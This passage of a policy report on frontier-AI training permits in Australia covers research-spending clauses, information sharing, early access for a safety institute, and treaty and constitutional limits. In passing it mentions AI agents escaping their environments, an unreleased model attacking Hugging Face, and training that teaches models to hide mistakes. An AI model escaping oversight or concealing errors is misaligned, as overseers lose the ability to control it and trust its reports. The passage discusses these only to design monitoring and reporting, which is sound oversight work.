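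Know-how is the most valuable item on the list and the one companies will resist sharing most. Requiring them to hand over training code or weights would also resemble the technology transfers that some investment treaties forbid, which the next section discusses. A milder requirement would be for companies to teach public-sector engineers skills that manuals rarely cover, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together when some fail every day.

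### Research clauses in oil and telecommunications

Under ANP's model contract, the research duty applies to an oil field in any year when the company owes "special participation", an extra charge on highly productive or profitable fields. The company must spend 1 per cent of the field's gross revenue on research into oil, gas or biofuels by 30 June of the following year. Accredited universities and research institutes must receive 30 to 40 per cent of the money, and another 30 to 40 per cent must go to developing new products or processes at Brazilian companies. The oil company can spend the rest in its own Brazilian laboratories, and it can count any overspending towards later years.

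ANP's *Relatório Anual de Tecnologia e Meio Ambiente* (2024) puts the total obligation under the clause since 1998 at R$34.4 billion, including R$4.2 billion (about US$0.8 billion) for 2024. By then the regulator had accredited 1,112 research units at 207 institutions to receive money. In 2025 companies contracted 830 projects with planned spending of about R$8.9 billion, according to ANP. IBP, the industry's trade body, says in *The RD&I Clause in the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2024) that the clause also helped pay for a particle accelerator and a supercomputing centre.

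ANP's main scholarship programme cost R$42.6 million in 2024, only about 1 per cent of that year's obligation, and supported 1,171 people, although many research projects probably employ students too. A government that mainly wants more researchers should therefore set a separate target for training them.

These figures show that a percentage clause can raise money for decades and spread it widely, but not how much of the research would have happened without it. The state-controlled company Petrobras accounts for 79 per cent of the total obligation, and it needed research on deep-water drilling whether or not a contract required it. The sums also vary with oil revenue, from R$1.5 billion in 2020 to R$4.4 billion in 2022, so laboratories struggle to offer long contracts unless someone saves money in the good years.

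The auditors' findings are more troubling. In a technical note on revising the rules, ANP (2025) reports that its inspectors had concentrated on accounts, had not assessed the projects' results and, because of a large backlog, had examined projects long after the work was done. Internal auditors recommended changes in 2016, but in 2023 they found that ANP had not made them and that the situation had worsened. Brazil's federal audit court added that the programme lacked clear medium- and long-term goals and that Brazilian suppliers took part in few projects, and it thought that weak oversight discouraged real innovation. In 2024 ANP tried two new kinds of audit, one of management and one of technology, modelled on the methods of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

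Brazil has changed the terms several times, but only for new contracts. Early contracts reserved at least half of the money for research institutions, and a later group added a minimum of 10 per cent for Brazilian companies. IBP, which represents the oil industry, argues that changing the conditions after companies have bid would violate their contracts. The industry has an obvious interest in this principle, but it is reasonable, and it would restrict a government less under a five-year training permit than under a decades-long oil contract.

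Canada's former condition on mobile spectrum is closer to a permit in legal form. Licensees had to spend at least 2 per cent of their adjusted gross revenue from the licensed spectrum on telecommunications research, averaged over the life of the licence. The averaging gave them flexibility but also let them postpone the spending. As in Brazil, the government could not tell from a spending floor which research would have happened anyway. The larger difference from AI is that a telephone company must put its antennas where its Canadian customers are, and an oil company must drill where the oil is. An AI developer can train in Texas and still sell to Australians, so a costly research clause is more likely to drive it away.

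### Whether research follows the data centres

The Australian Academy of Science told the government in its submission that hosting data centres onshore does not build AI capability on its own. The argument is sound because a running site needs electricians, technicians and security guards, while the researchers who use it can log in from San Francisco. Brazil's oil industry had a local research problem, because companies had to learn how to drill in the deep water off the country's coast. A training run in Queensland, by contrast, poses almost the same scientific problems as one in Texas, so a developer has little need to ask Australian scientists for help.

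Government officials are more optimistic. Information Age reports that Abigail Bradshaw of the Australian Signals Directorate told the parliamentary inquiry that hosting training could help to "attract and retain Australian technical expertise at the frontier". But the Australians who left Silicon Valley for the AI Safety Institute returned before any company had trained a frontier model in Australia. Their return is evidence that an interesting public institution attracts talent, which is at least as strong an argument for increasing the institute's budget as for training models locally.

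The United States Studies Centre also warns against treating American-owned data centres as a form of national control over AI. It thinks hosting could still help Australia negotiate, because a company or government that wants Australian land and power may offer good access to models in return. By the same reasoning, a government that wants laboratories, doctoral places or joint projects has to write them into the terms, and it will get more if it does so before the company has chosen a site.

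The academy wants frontier developers to help train a skilled workforce and improve researchers' AI skills by running or funding education programmes. If the requirement were vague, a company could meet it with an online course about its own products. A better clause would require developers to pay universities to teach methods that work with any company's models, and would require a count of the researchers who went on to use those methods.

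### What to share, with whom and when

Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to share details with trusted bodies where publication would be harmful. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight kinds of information that they could provide:

- when training will start and finish;
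- how much compute it will use;
- what is in the training data;
- how capable and how dangerous the company expects the model to be;
- how it will monitor the model during training;
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them;
- how it protects the site, the staff and the network;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Officials can check some of these answers against each other. Suppose a developer says it will run 100,000 chips for 100 days and use 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the job would take only 29 days, and an official should ask what the chips will do for the other 71. Expected capability is harder to check this way. Larger runs usually produce better models, but Belfield acknowledges that the forecasts are inexact and that training can bring surprises. The authority therefore needs a plan before the run and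 test results during it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) divides information by who should receive it. Only governments would get details of how a company develops its models, such as its data, hardware and training methods. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. The table combines this division with Belfield's list. Where the two papers leave a choice open, the entries are judgment calls.

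| When | Information | Government or safety institute | Other developers and vetted experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Dates, compute and expected capabilities | Everything | Same as the public | Approximate dates, and whether the model may reach a risk threshold |
| Before training | Data, location and security | Everything | Same as the public | Broad description of the data, and whether security meets a named standard |
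| Before training | Who will test the model, and for how long | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| During training | Test results and unexpected dangerous capabilities | Everything, promptly | Warnings they can act on | Usually nothing until safeguards are ready |
| Before release | The model, test results and safety methods | Early access and full results | Results and methods, without instructions an attacker could use | Summary at release |

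Belfield sees considerable benefits in publishing training dates, because schools, universities and job centres could prepare for a new model. Developers may fear that rivals will change their release plans in response. Approximate dates should satisfy both sides, since a job centre does not need to know the exact week.

Companies might also object that the paperwork is a burden. Belfield replies that they already have the information, because nobody starts such an expensive project without a schedule, a budget and a testing plan. He also doubts that companies can keep locations secret for long, since satellite images can show the gas turbines beside a very large site. Disclosing training data is more difficult, because a description could help authors sue. A permit that protects companies from copyright claims would remove that risk for copying done under the permit, but not for books that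 a company copied earlier.

Some information concerns both development and safety. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less harmful and more useful to customers. A developer that shared this method as a safety measure would also help its competitors build a better product. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but do not draw a precise line between the two kinds of information. A permit could let the safety institute decide disputed cases, with a presumption that a developer must share any method whose main effect is to prevent serious harm.

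Kolt and colleagues would also share information only with developers that contribute some themselves. This is a good rule for safety methods, because it stops a company from using everyone else's work while hiding its own. Urgent warnings should be exempt, since a model with a dangerous flaw threatens the public whether or not its developer has cooperated.

### Early access for a national institute

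The Seoul commitments name home governments as recipients of confidential details. The home government of Anthropic and OpenAI is the United States, so an Australian permit would require more than the companies expressly promised. Bradshaw suggested giving officials access before release, which would let them propose safety improvements as well as run tests.

A company could satisfy a clause that promised only "early access" with an unfinished version, a low limit on questions per hour, or an account opened on the Friday before a Monday release. The permit should require at least 30 days of access before release to the version the company intends to sell and to another version without safeguards, with enough capacity for automated tests. If staff start using the model for their own work earlier than that, access should begin then, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. OpenAI's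 attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model.

The Australian institute would struggle to use such access well. Its budget is A$7.5 million, while Britain's institute has £66 million (A$132 million), according to the United States Studies Centre. At A$200,000 a person, the Australian budget would pay for about 37 staff and leave nothing for computing. The centre recommends that the institute specialise in national-security tests, because institutes elsewhere can do more general work. Advance notice would also help a small team plan its year around the expected dates.

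Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: good information security, technical competence, the power to act, and independence. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. In Australia that would favour the Signals Directorate for cyber tests, since the government is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years to expand the directorate's capabilities. But the directorate carries out cyberattacks as well as defending against them. A model that is good at finding software flaws would be useful to it as a weapon, so it might be reluctant to recommend changes that weakened that ability. The directorate could run the tests while the safety institute, or a separate regulator, decided what the company must do about the results.

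American law could block access altogether. If the United States issued an order like the export controls of June 2026 before a model's release, the company could not comply with the Australian clause. The centre proposes an agreement to exempt Australia from such controls, similar to the one that already exempts it for some defence equipment. Without such an agreement, the permit could require the company to report the obstacle immediately and delay the model's release in Australia until officials had tested it. Australian users would also have to wait for the model, which would be a serious drawback.

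Governments have so far relied mostly on voluntary agreements. Anthropic has signed a memorandum with Australia that covers safety collaboration, the sharing of economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the centre considers stronger because each company also commits to deploying its AI in government. Such agreements are quick to make and build useful contacts. A permit condition would add a penalty for supplying the model late.

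### The Bell patents

The best-measured case of compulsory sharing is the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. The American government sued in 1949 to break it up. The case was settled in 1956 by a consent decree that left the company intact but required it to license all its existing patents without charge. There were 7,820 of them, or 1.3 per cent of all patents then in force in the United States.

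Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Citations rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 in total, in the first five years. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Small companies may have gained more because they had found it harder to negotiate licences.

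But there was no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies bought equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival that could use Bell's patents for free still had almost no customers. In the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other owners and again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications equipment.

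This is good evidence that sharing technology can help newcomers in markets its owner does not control. An Australian start-up that learned how Anthropic trains its models would still lack the chips and money to compete with Anthropic, but a company that used the same knowledge to build better software for mines or hospitals might do well.

The case is weaker evidence for a duty to reveal secrets. Bell had already published its inventions in the patents, and the decree only stopped it from charging for their use or refusing permission. Much of what a frontier developer knows is unpublished, and a government could not make it secret again after a leak. The free licences also covered inventions Bell had already made, so they could not discourage that work. But a company that knew in advance that a permit condition would cover its future discoveries could do its most valuable research in another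 country.

Bell also had an unusually secure business with regulated profits, yet it still did somewhat less work that built on its own patents. Results also differ by field. Watzinger and colleagues cite one study in which later innovation rose by 50 per cent after courts struck down patents, and another that found no effect from gene patents.

### Dangerous knowledge and trade secrets

The argument for sharing is stronger for safety findings than for other know-how. If one developer discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes and shares the finding, every other developer can avoid the problem with almost no effort or expense. The discoverer can still avoid it too. It may lose a small commercial advantage, but the public gets several safer models instead of one.

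Some findings also help attackers. Under the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, other developers and outside experts would learn whether a model can identify the most dangerous accessible germs or help turn them into weapons. The score on such a test is a useful warning, but the model's answers could include instructions for making a weapon. Recipients should therefore get the score and a description of the method, while officials who need the answers should read them on the company's secure machines. Some risk would remain, because a criminal could use the score to decide which model to try. This is a reason to delay publication until the company has added safeguards.

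A company that expects competitors to learn its trade secrets may record less or do the work elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The permit should therefore set a minimum programme of tests, so that a company cannot avoid bad results by skipping tests. Giving technical details only to the government protects the company from its rivals as long as officials keep them secret, but a host government that wants its own AI industry has some incentive to share them. The law could forbid the safety institute from passing the details to officials who promote local companies, exempt the details from freedom-of-information requests, and bar the institute's staff from joining a competitor for a year.

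### Company money and the choice of research

When a company pays for research, it can influence which questions researchers ask. In Brazil the oil companies propose the projects, and ANP calculated that only 13.7 per cent of the value of those submitted in 2024 matched the government's priority themes, even after the amount had roughly doubled in a year. According to IBP, 56 per cent of the projects authorised since 2016 are in oil and gas exploration and production. This is consistent with a clause that exists to support the industry. AI companies with the same freedom would probably fund work that improved their products, and few would choose to fund a study of whether those products had put Australians out of work.

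Research can also favour the sponsor even when the sponsor gives no instructions. An academic who hopes for a second grant or needs continued access to a model has a reason to avoid an awkward subject or soften a conclusion.

An independent fund would address much of this. The company would pay an amount fixed by formula, and a panel of scientists would choose the projects and publish its decisions. The company could suggest topics but would have no veto. A separate rule would protect researchers' access to the models, because researchers with independent funding but no access could do little work on frontier AI.

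Independence from the company also means distance from its engineers, who know which problems are hard. Joint work with them may be the quickest way for Australians to learn skills that nobody has written down. A sensible division would send perhaps two-thirds of the money to the fund and let the company spend the rest on joint projects with universities, under contracts that guarantee the right to publish. The fund should keep back a few per cent for independent reviews of the results. Brazil's regulator was still working out how to assess the results of its research clause 27 years after the clause began.

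## Legal limits on permit conditions

Treaties and constitutions restrict what a government may demand in return for a permit. When Canada required oil companies to spend more on research in Newfoundland, two American investors challenged the requirement in arbitration under a trade agreement and won. The US Constitution limits what an authority can demand from a permit applicant, and Congress is considering bills that would override some state AI laws. Incident reporting is unlikely to conflict with most of these limits. A compute reserve and a research obligation are more open to legal challenge, and the risk depends largely on how a government drafts them.

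### Performance requirements in investment treaties

In an investment treaty, countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for property the state takes. Some treaties also restrict performance requirements, demands that a foreign investor do something for the host economy, such as buy locally or transfer technology. A paper by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD 2011) found that the most common approach was to leave such demands unrestricted. Other treaties adopt or go beyond the World Trade Organization's rules on investment measures, which concern trade in goods.

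Many treaties that restrict performance requirements distinguish a flat requirement, such as making every data centre fund local research, from a condition attached to an advantage, such as a lower tax for data centres that fund it. An investor can turn down the advantage and still operate. A study by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) analyses the two separately and notes that some treaties restrict flat requirements but do not mention conditions attached to advantages. For negotiators who want to narrow a ban, IISD's *A Sustainability Toolkit for Trade Negotiators* suggests exempting requirements that are not mandatory.

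### The Australia–US agreement

Article 11.9 of the Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement (*Chapter Eleven*, published by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT) contains both kinds of ban. The table shows how they differ.

| Demand | As a flat requirement | As a condition of an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a given level of domestic content | Banned | Banned |
| Buy or prefer local goods | Banned | Banned |
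| Tie imports, or local sales, to exports or foreign exchange | Banned | Banned |
| Export a given amount | Banned | Not banned |
| Transfer technology or other proprietary knowledge to a person in the country | Banned | Not banned |
| Supply a market exclusively from the country | Banned | Not banned |
| Carry out research, train or employ workers, or supply a service in the country | Not listed | Expressly allowed |

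The article also states that it covers only the requirements it lists. It protects third-country investors as well as American ones, so it would apply to the Singaporean company that plans to build Anthropic's data centre in Queensland.

Neither list includes incident reporting. Telling officials that an agent escaped, and how, does not give anyone the technology, though a developer could argue that a detailed report transfers proprietary knowledge. The ban on technology transfer also has exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health, and for disclosure rules that respect the international standard for protecting trade secrets. The chapter also preserves each government's power to obtain information when it applies its laws fairly and in good faith.

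The article does not list a compute reserve either. Its ban on preferring local suppliers covers only goods, and accelerator time is a service that the company provides. The reserve would conflict with the article if the permit also required the company to fill the public racks with Australian-made equipment.

Other articles matter more for a reserve. Australia may not treat American investors less favourably than its own in similar circumstances, so a reserve that named foreign developers would be hard to defend. A size threshold that only foreign companies met would be easier to justify, since a very large site differs from a small one. The government must also pay fair market value for property it expropriates. If it took over the reserved machines against the company's will and paid their depreciated book value, it could owe the difference between that and their market value. The reserve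 itself is unlikely to count as expropriation if the company knew of it before ordering its chips, because one factor in the treaty is whether a measure upsets the reasonable expectations behind an investment.

This agreement mostly allows research obligations. Its list of banned requirements does not include spending money on Australian research or training Australian researchers, and the agreement expressly lets the government attach both as conditions of an advantage. The agreement bans a flat requirement that a company hand over its training methods, but does not ban this as a condition of an advantage. Whether a permit can include that condition therefore depends on whether the permit is an advantage. A bargain permit that protects a company from copyright claims looks like one. The conditions of a safety permit, without which nobody may train, look more like flat requirements, whatever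 the statute calls them.

A government could abuse this distinction by banning an activity and then selling exemptions. Australia is in a better position because its copyright law restricted copying long before anyone wanted to train a frontier model there. Early access to models is less risky if officials test a model on the company's own machines. If they demanded a copy of the weights, they would probably have to rely on the exception for human life and health.

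An American developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI cannot enforce any of this itself and would have to persuade the United States government to bring the case. The agreement gives investors no general right to take Australia to arbitration, and provides only for the two governments to discuss creating one if circumstances change. Some of Australia's other treaties allow investors to sue. The tobacco company Philip Morris used a Hong Kong subsidiary to challenge Australia's plain packaging law under one of these, but a tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015 because the company had restructured itself to get access to the treaty.

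### Mobil and Murphy Oil v. Canada

The Canadian case concerned Hibernia and Terra Nova, two oil projects off Newfoundland. A 1987 federal law required companies there to have a "benefits plan" that provided for spending on research, education and training in the province, but it set no amount. The regulator, a joint federal and provincial board, approved a plan for each project, and the companies went ahead.

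In November 2004 the board adopted guidelines, backdated to April, that required operators to spend a percentage of their revenue on research and training in Newfoundland. It then made compliance a condition of each project's authorisation. Mobil and Murphy Oil, which owned shares in both projects, challenged the guidelines under Canadian law and lost. In 2007 they began arbitration under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and claimed about C$66 million, according to *NAFTA*, Global Affairs Canada's account of claims against the country.

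Their main argument relied on Article 1106, which prohibited governments from requiring an investor to buy, use or prefer local goods or services. Canada replied that research and training were not "services", that the guidelines did not compel anyone to buy locally, and that a company could comply by doing the research itself. In 2012 the three arbitrators rejected all these arguments. They accepted that an operator might find a few ways to comply without buying locally, but thought that in practice the guidelines would require local spending. They also held that in-house research counted as a service, because a service did not have to pass from one company to another.

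The companies lost their other claim, that Canada had treated them unfairly. The arbitrators said this part of the treaty protected investors only against egregious conduct. A broken promise could be relevant if the government had made it clearly and explicitly to attract the investment, but nobody had promised Mobil or Murphy that the board would leave the research duty unchanged.

Canada still had a good defence, because it had reserved the 1987 law when it signed NAFTA. The reservation exempted the law from Article 1106, along with any "subordinate measure" adopted under the law and consistent with it. All three arbitrators agreed that the guidelines were consistent with the law itself, but two held that the guidelines also had to be consistent with the earlier benefits plans. That majority found that they were not, because they added spending, reporting, advance approval and a new way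 of collecting the money, which together changed the kind of oversight the companies faced.

Philippe Sands, the third arbitrator, would have dismissed the case. He pointed out in *Partial Dissenting Opinion* that the treaty required consistency with "the measure", and that the only measure Canada had listed was the 1987 law. The majority gave those words two meanings. It looked only to the law to decide whether the board had authority to issue the guidelines, but to both the law and the benefits plans to decide whether the guidelines were consistent. NAFTA barred amendments that made a reserved law less compatible with the treaty, but it set no such test for subordinate measures, and Sands thought the majority had in effect invented one.

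Sands has the better reading of the text. The majority worried, with reason, that a government could avoid the test for amendments by changing its subordinate rules instead, but the negotiators could have closed that gap themselves. *Mobil v. Canada*, a commentary on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, warns that the majority's approach could expose governments to liability they did not foresee, and adds that the dissent may weaken the award's influence. Other tribunals do not have to follow the majority, but a government can no longer be sure that a broad reservation will protect it.

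In 2015 the tribunal awarded Mobil C$13.9 million and Murphy C$3.4 million, plus interest, for the years 2004 to 2012. That was about a quarter of what they had claimed. The majority found future losses too uncertain and compensated the companies only for sums they had already paid or were firmly committed to pay. A court in Ontario refused to set the award aside, and Canada paid in April 2016.

The guidelines stayed in force, so Mobil brought a second case for its later losses and eventually sought damages up to the end of the projects, as late as 2047. The parties settled in February 2020, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. Mealey's (2020), an American legal news service, put the settlement at about $26.3 million. *ExxonMobil & Canada Enter Landmark Settlement in NAFTA Arbitration* (Posgate, 2020) reported, based on an announcement by the company's lawyers, that a related reform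 would significantly cut the required research spending. The compensation was small for the oil industry, but Canada also had to weaken the policy.

### What the case means for an AI research obligation

A permit clause might require an AI developer to spend 1 per cent of its local costs on research, half of it at universities. Such a clause would be more vulnerable to legal challenge under NAFTA's wording than Newfoundland's guidelines were, because it would expressly require the company to pay local institutions. It would probably be lawful under the Australia–US agreement, because the equivalent ban mentions only goods. A government therefore has to check the exact wording of every treaty that might protect the developer, its parent companies or its landlord.

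A permit would also be safer if it set the percentage and the base before the company invested, and left any increase until renewal. Canada had a research duty in its law for years without losing a case over it, but lost one after it increased the duty for companies that had already built their platforms. Ministers should be careful about assuring developers that no further conditions will follow, because the claim of unfair treatment against Canada failed on the ground that it had made no such promise.

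The tribunal based damages on how far the required spending exceeded what the companies would have spent on research and training anyway. A government might therefore have to pay more the more additional research it obtained, and would owe nothing if it obtained none. This is a strong reason to attach the research obligation to an advantage the company wants, wherever the treaty allows it.

### Property demands under American law

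The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Officials could evade this by withholding a permit until the applicant gave up the property, so the Supreme Court limits such demands. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), it held that a demand for land in return for a building permit must have an "essential nexus" to the harm the project would cause and be roughly proportional to that harm.

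In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court held that this test also applies when officials demand money instead of land, and when they deny a permit because the owner rejects their demand. Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of wetland in Florida and offered to protect about 11 more. The district told him to build on one acre instead, or to pay for improvements to public land several miles away. When he refused, it denied the permit. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Court held that a demand is not exempt from the test just because a legislature imposed it. Sheetz had paid a traffic fee of $23,420, set by a county schedule, to put a manufactured home on his land. The Court did not decide whether a fee for a whole class of projects must be tailored as closely as a demand on one owner.

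These cases are a serious problem for an American county that wants free computing time in return for approving a data centre. Computing time would do nothing for the local water supply or roads, so the demand would probably fail the nexus test, however little the county asked for. The county could instead demand that the operator pay for the pipes and substations the site needs.

It is less clear whether the same test applies to a licence to train a model, because these cases were about land. A company would also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), about a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to raise the price of the rest. In one year the share was 47 per cent. The government argued that growers accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed, because selling produce was not a special benefit the government could withhold until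 growers gave up their property.

The government's best reply comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Court let a federal agency use and disclose companies' test data as a condition of registering pesticides. In *Horne* the Court distinguished that case partly because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are not. A frontier model that can break into other companies' computers is closer to a pesticide. That danger justifies conditions that address it, such as testing and reporting, but does not obviously justify requiring a developer to give a tenth of its machines to climate scientists.

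A reserve would be easier to defend in court if the company received something it was not otherwise entitled to, such as scarce public land or electricity. In 1996, a US federal appeals court upheld a requirement that satellite broadcasters, which were using public airwaves, reserve some of their channels. A developer that buys its own chips and trains on private land uses no comparable public resource. A tax would also be legally safer than a reserve, because the Supreme Court does not treat ordinary taxes as takings.

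Australia's constitution requires federal laws that acquire property to provide "just terms", and a law that imposes a tax may deal only with taxation. In 1993 the High Court struck down a levy on blank cassette tapes, meant to compensate copyright owners for home copying, because it was a tax imposed by a law on another subject. A compulsory research levy should therefore have its own act, separate from the one that creates the permit.

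### Reports, speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment protects companies as well as people from some laws that compel them to speak. Courts are more lenient when the government requires a company to disclose plain facts about its own products. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made a lawyer disclose in his advertisements that clients might owe costs. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought this forced companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects.

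A notice that an agent entered a hospital's network at a certain time states a fact, like the lawyer's disclosure of costs. It also goes to officials rather than the public, and so is closer to the tax returns and accident reports that companies file routinely. A duty to publish an essay on whether a model threatens humanity would be more open to challenge. Asking for facts is therefore better for constitutional as well as practical reasons, although a safety report needs some judgment about causes. An American corporation also cannot refuse to report by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals.

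A company's trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found that a company had no claim over data it submitted after the law gave notice that the agency might disclose them, but that disclosing data submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality could be a taking. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The court did so even though the state had not promised secrecy.

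A reporting duty can avoid most trade-secret problems if the law specifies in advance what officials will publish and when. A published summary that named the developer and explained the harm would rarely need to reveal a trade secret. Training code would reveal trade secrets, but inspectors can examine it on the company's machines. A compute reserve exposes fewer secrets, but the company should be able to leave the layout of its private network out of the records it gives the allocating body.

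### Federal override of state AI laws

Congress can override state law, but an executive order alone cannot. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump responded that December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such lawsuits need a legal basis, such as conflict with a federal statute or an unconstitutional burden on trade between states. Showing only that a state law raises a national company's costs is not enough.

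In November 2026 Congress was considering several competing AI safety proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises one of them, a draft by Anthropic. The draft follows a framework that covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

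The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, probably including California's and New York's reporting rules. A state compute reserve or research obligation falls outside those categories and might remain valid, though the final wording could easily change that. The draft would also give the federal government much less power than a training permit would. The Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

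A single national rule would spare developers duplicate reports, but Congress could replace the state laws with a weaker federal one. California's law avoids that risk by accepting compliance with equivalent federal rules. Anthropic has a clear interest in a single standard because it wrote the draft and would be regulated under it.

### What existing powers allow

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, found that the American government could not fully track and license frontier AI without new legislation, but that it could use several existing powers to do so in part.

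Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, was the best fit for incident reporting because it lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. President Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report training runs, security measures and test results. Critics objected that the act was about production, not restriction, but Bullock and colleagues found this objection legally dubious. Officials had mostly used section 705 for industry surveys, the last of which to cover the AI sector dated from 1994.

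Another part of the act lets the president allocate resources for national defence. That power might support a computing reserve for military work, or perhaps for testing dangerous models, but it is unlikely to support one for coral reef research. The government could also attach conditions to federal contracts and possibly to grants. Such conditions are the most natural existing basis for a research obligation, though they reach only companies that want federal money.

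Since the survey, Trump has revoked Biden's order, and with it the instruction to collect the reports. Congress had last renewed the act until September 2025, so any new use depends on a further renewal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which makes it riskier to stretch an old law to cover AI.

The survey predicted that the government would make further use of export controls, and they have since become more important. The Commerce Department's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 show how forceful they can be. The government could attach reporting conditions to an export licence, but the licence applies when technology goes to foreigners, so a company that trained a model and kept it in the country might not need one. The voluntary framework that the White House set up the same month provides no basis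 for a mandatory licence. The government would still need Congress to authorise a national training permit with all three conditions.

Australia has a stronger existing power over foreign developers, because the Treasurer can attach conditions when approving certain foreign investments. The Treasurer could use this power to secure commitments from a company that buys or leases a large site. It would not cover Australian-owned developers, and conditions negotiated one deal at a time would be harder for the public to check than those set by statute.

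### Drafting to reduce the risk

| Condition | Main legal risk | Drafting choices that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | In the United States, publication of trade secrets, and federal override of a state duty | Ask mainly for facts; state in advance what officials will publish and when; inspect sensitive code on the company's machines; accept an equivalent federal report |
| Compute reserve | In the United States, a claim that the government is taking property for a purpose unrelated to the harm | Offer a real benefit in return; pay for the time, or use a tax instead; announce the share before the company builds; apply the same rule to local and foreign companies |
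| Research obligation | A treaty ban on performance requirements, especially if the duty includes technology transfer or grows after the company has invested | Attach it to an advantage; fix the formula until renewal; do not require local goods; keep transfers of know-how voluntary; check every treaty that could protect the investor |

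## Enforcement, relocation and the alternatives to a permit

A permit condition works only if the authority can detect and punish a breach, and if the company would rather accept the condition than train somewhere else. Incident reporting is the hardest of the three duties to check, because an authority that receives no reports cannot tell whether a developer had no incidents or failed to report them. A compute reserve is easier to check, but it costs the company more and gives it more reason to leave.

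### Checking compliance

An authority can compare a developer's compute figures with the site's electricity meter readings. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed and power use, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 9.7 gigawatt-hours. A 100-megawatt site draws that much in four days. If the developer declares one such run in a month when the site was at full power, it has to account for the other 26 days in its records.

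The meter cannot distinguish training from inference, so inspectors also need purchase records for the chips and logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to the chips. If the developer rents its data centre, the operator can independently supply the power and hardware records. ControlAI's proposed compute licence would require operators to keep records of their hardware and customers.

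The body that allocates time on a compute reserve can compare the company's usage logs with users' records. It can also submit a short standard job at random times to detect whether the company has substituted slower chips.

Incident reporting needs a different kind of check because the worst breach, failing to report an incident, leaves no report to examine. Auditors can read a sample of agent logs and look for events that the developer should have reported. The authority can also run drills in which an evaluator sends a harmless agent outside its assigned environment and times how long the developer takes to notice and report it.

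California's law on frontier models is an early test of how governments can verify what developers tell them. In their November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. They also name three early choices that will affect the results for years: which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports.

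Detail is especially important for a permit because an auditor can check a promise to review agent logs within 24 hours but can do little with a promise to monitor agents appropriately.

Auditors also need access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies do not draw on such information extensively, as audits in older industries normally do. A permit could guarantee that access. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Annual audits would probably be enough for research spending and reserved hours, but incident monitoring needs something closer to continuous checking.

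Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. A permit could specify their funding, access and reporting line.

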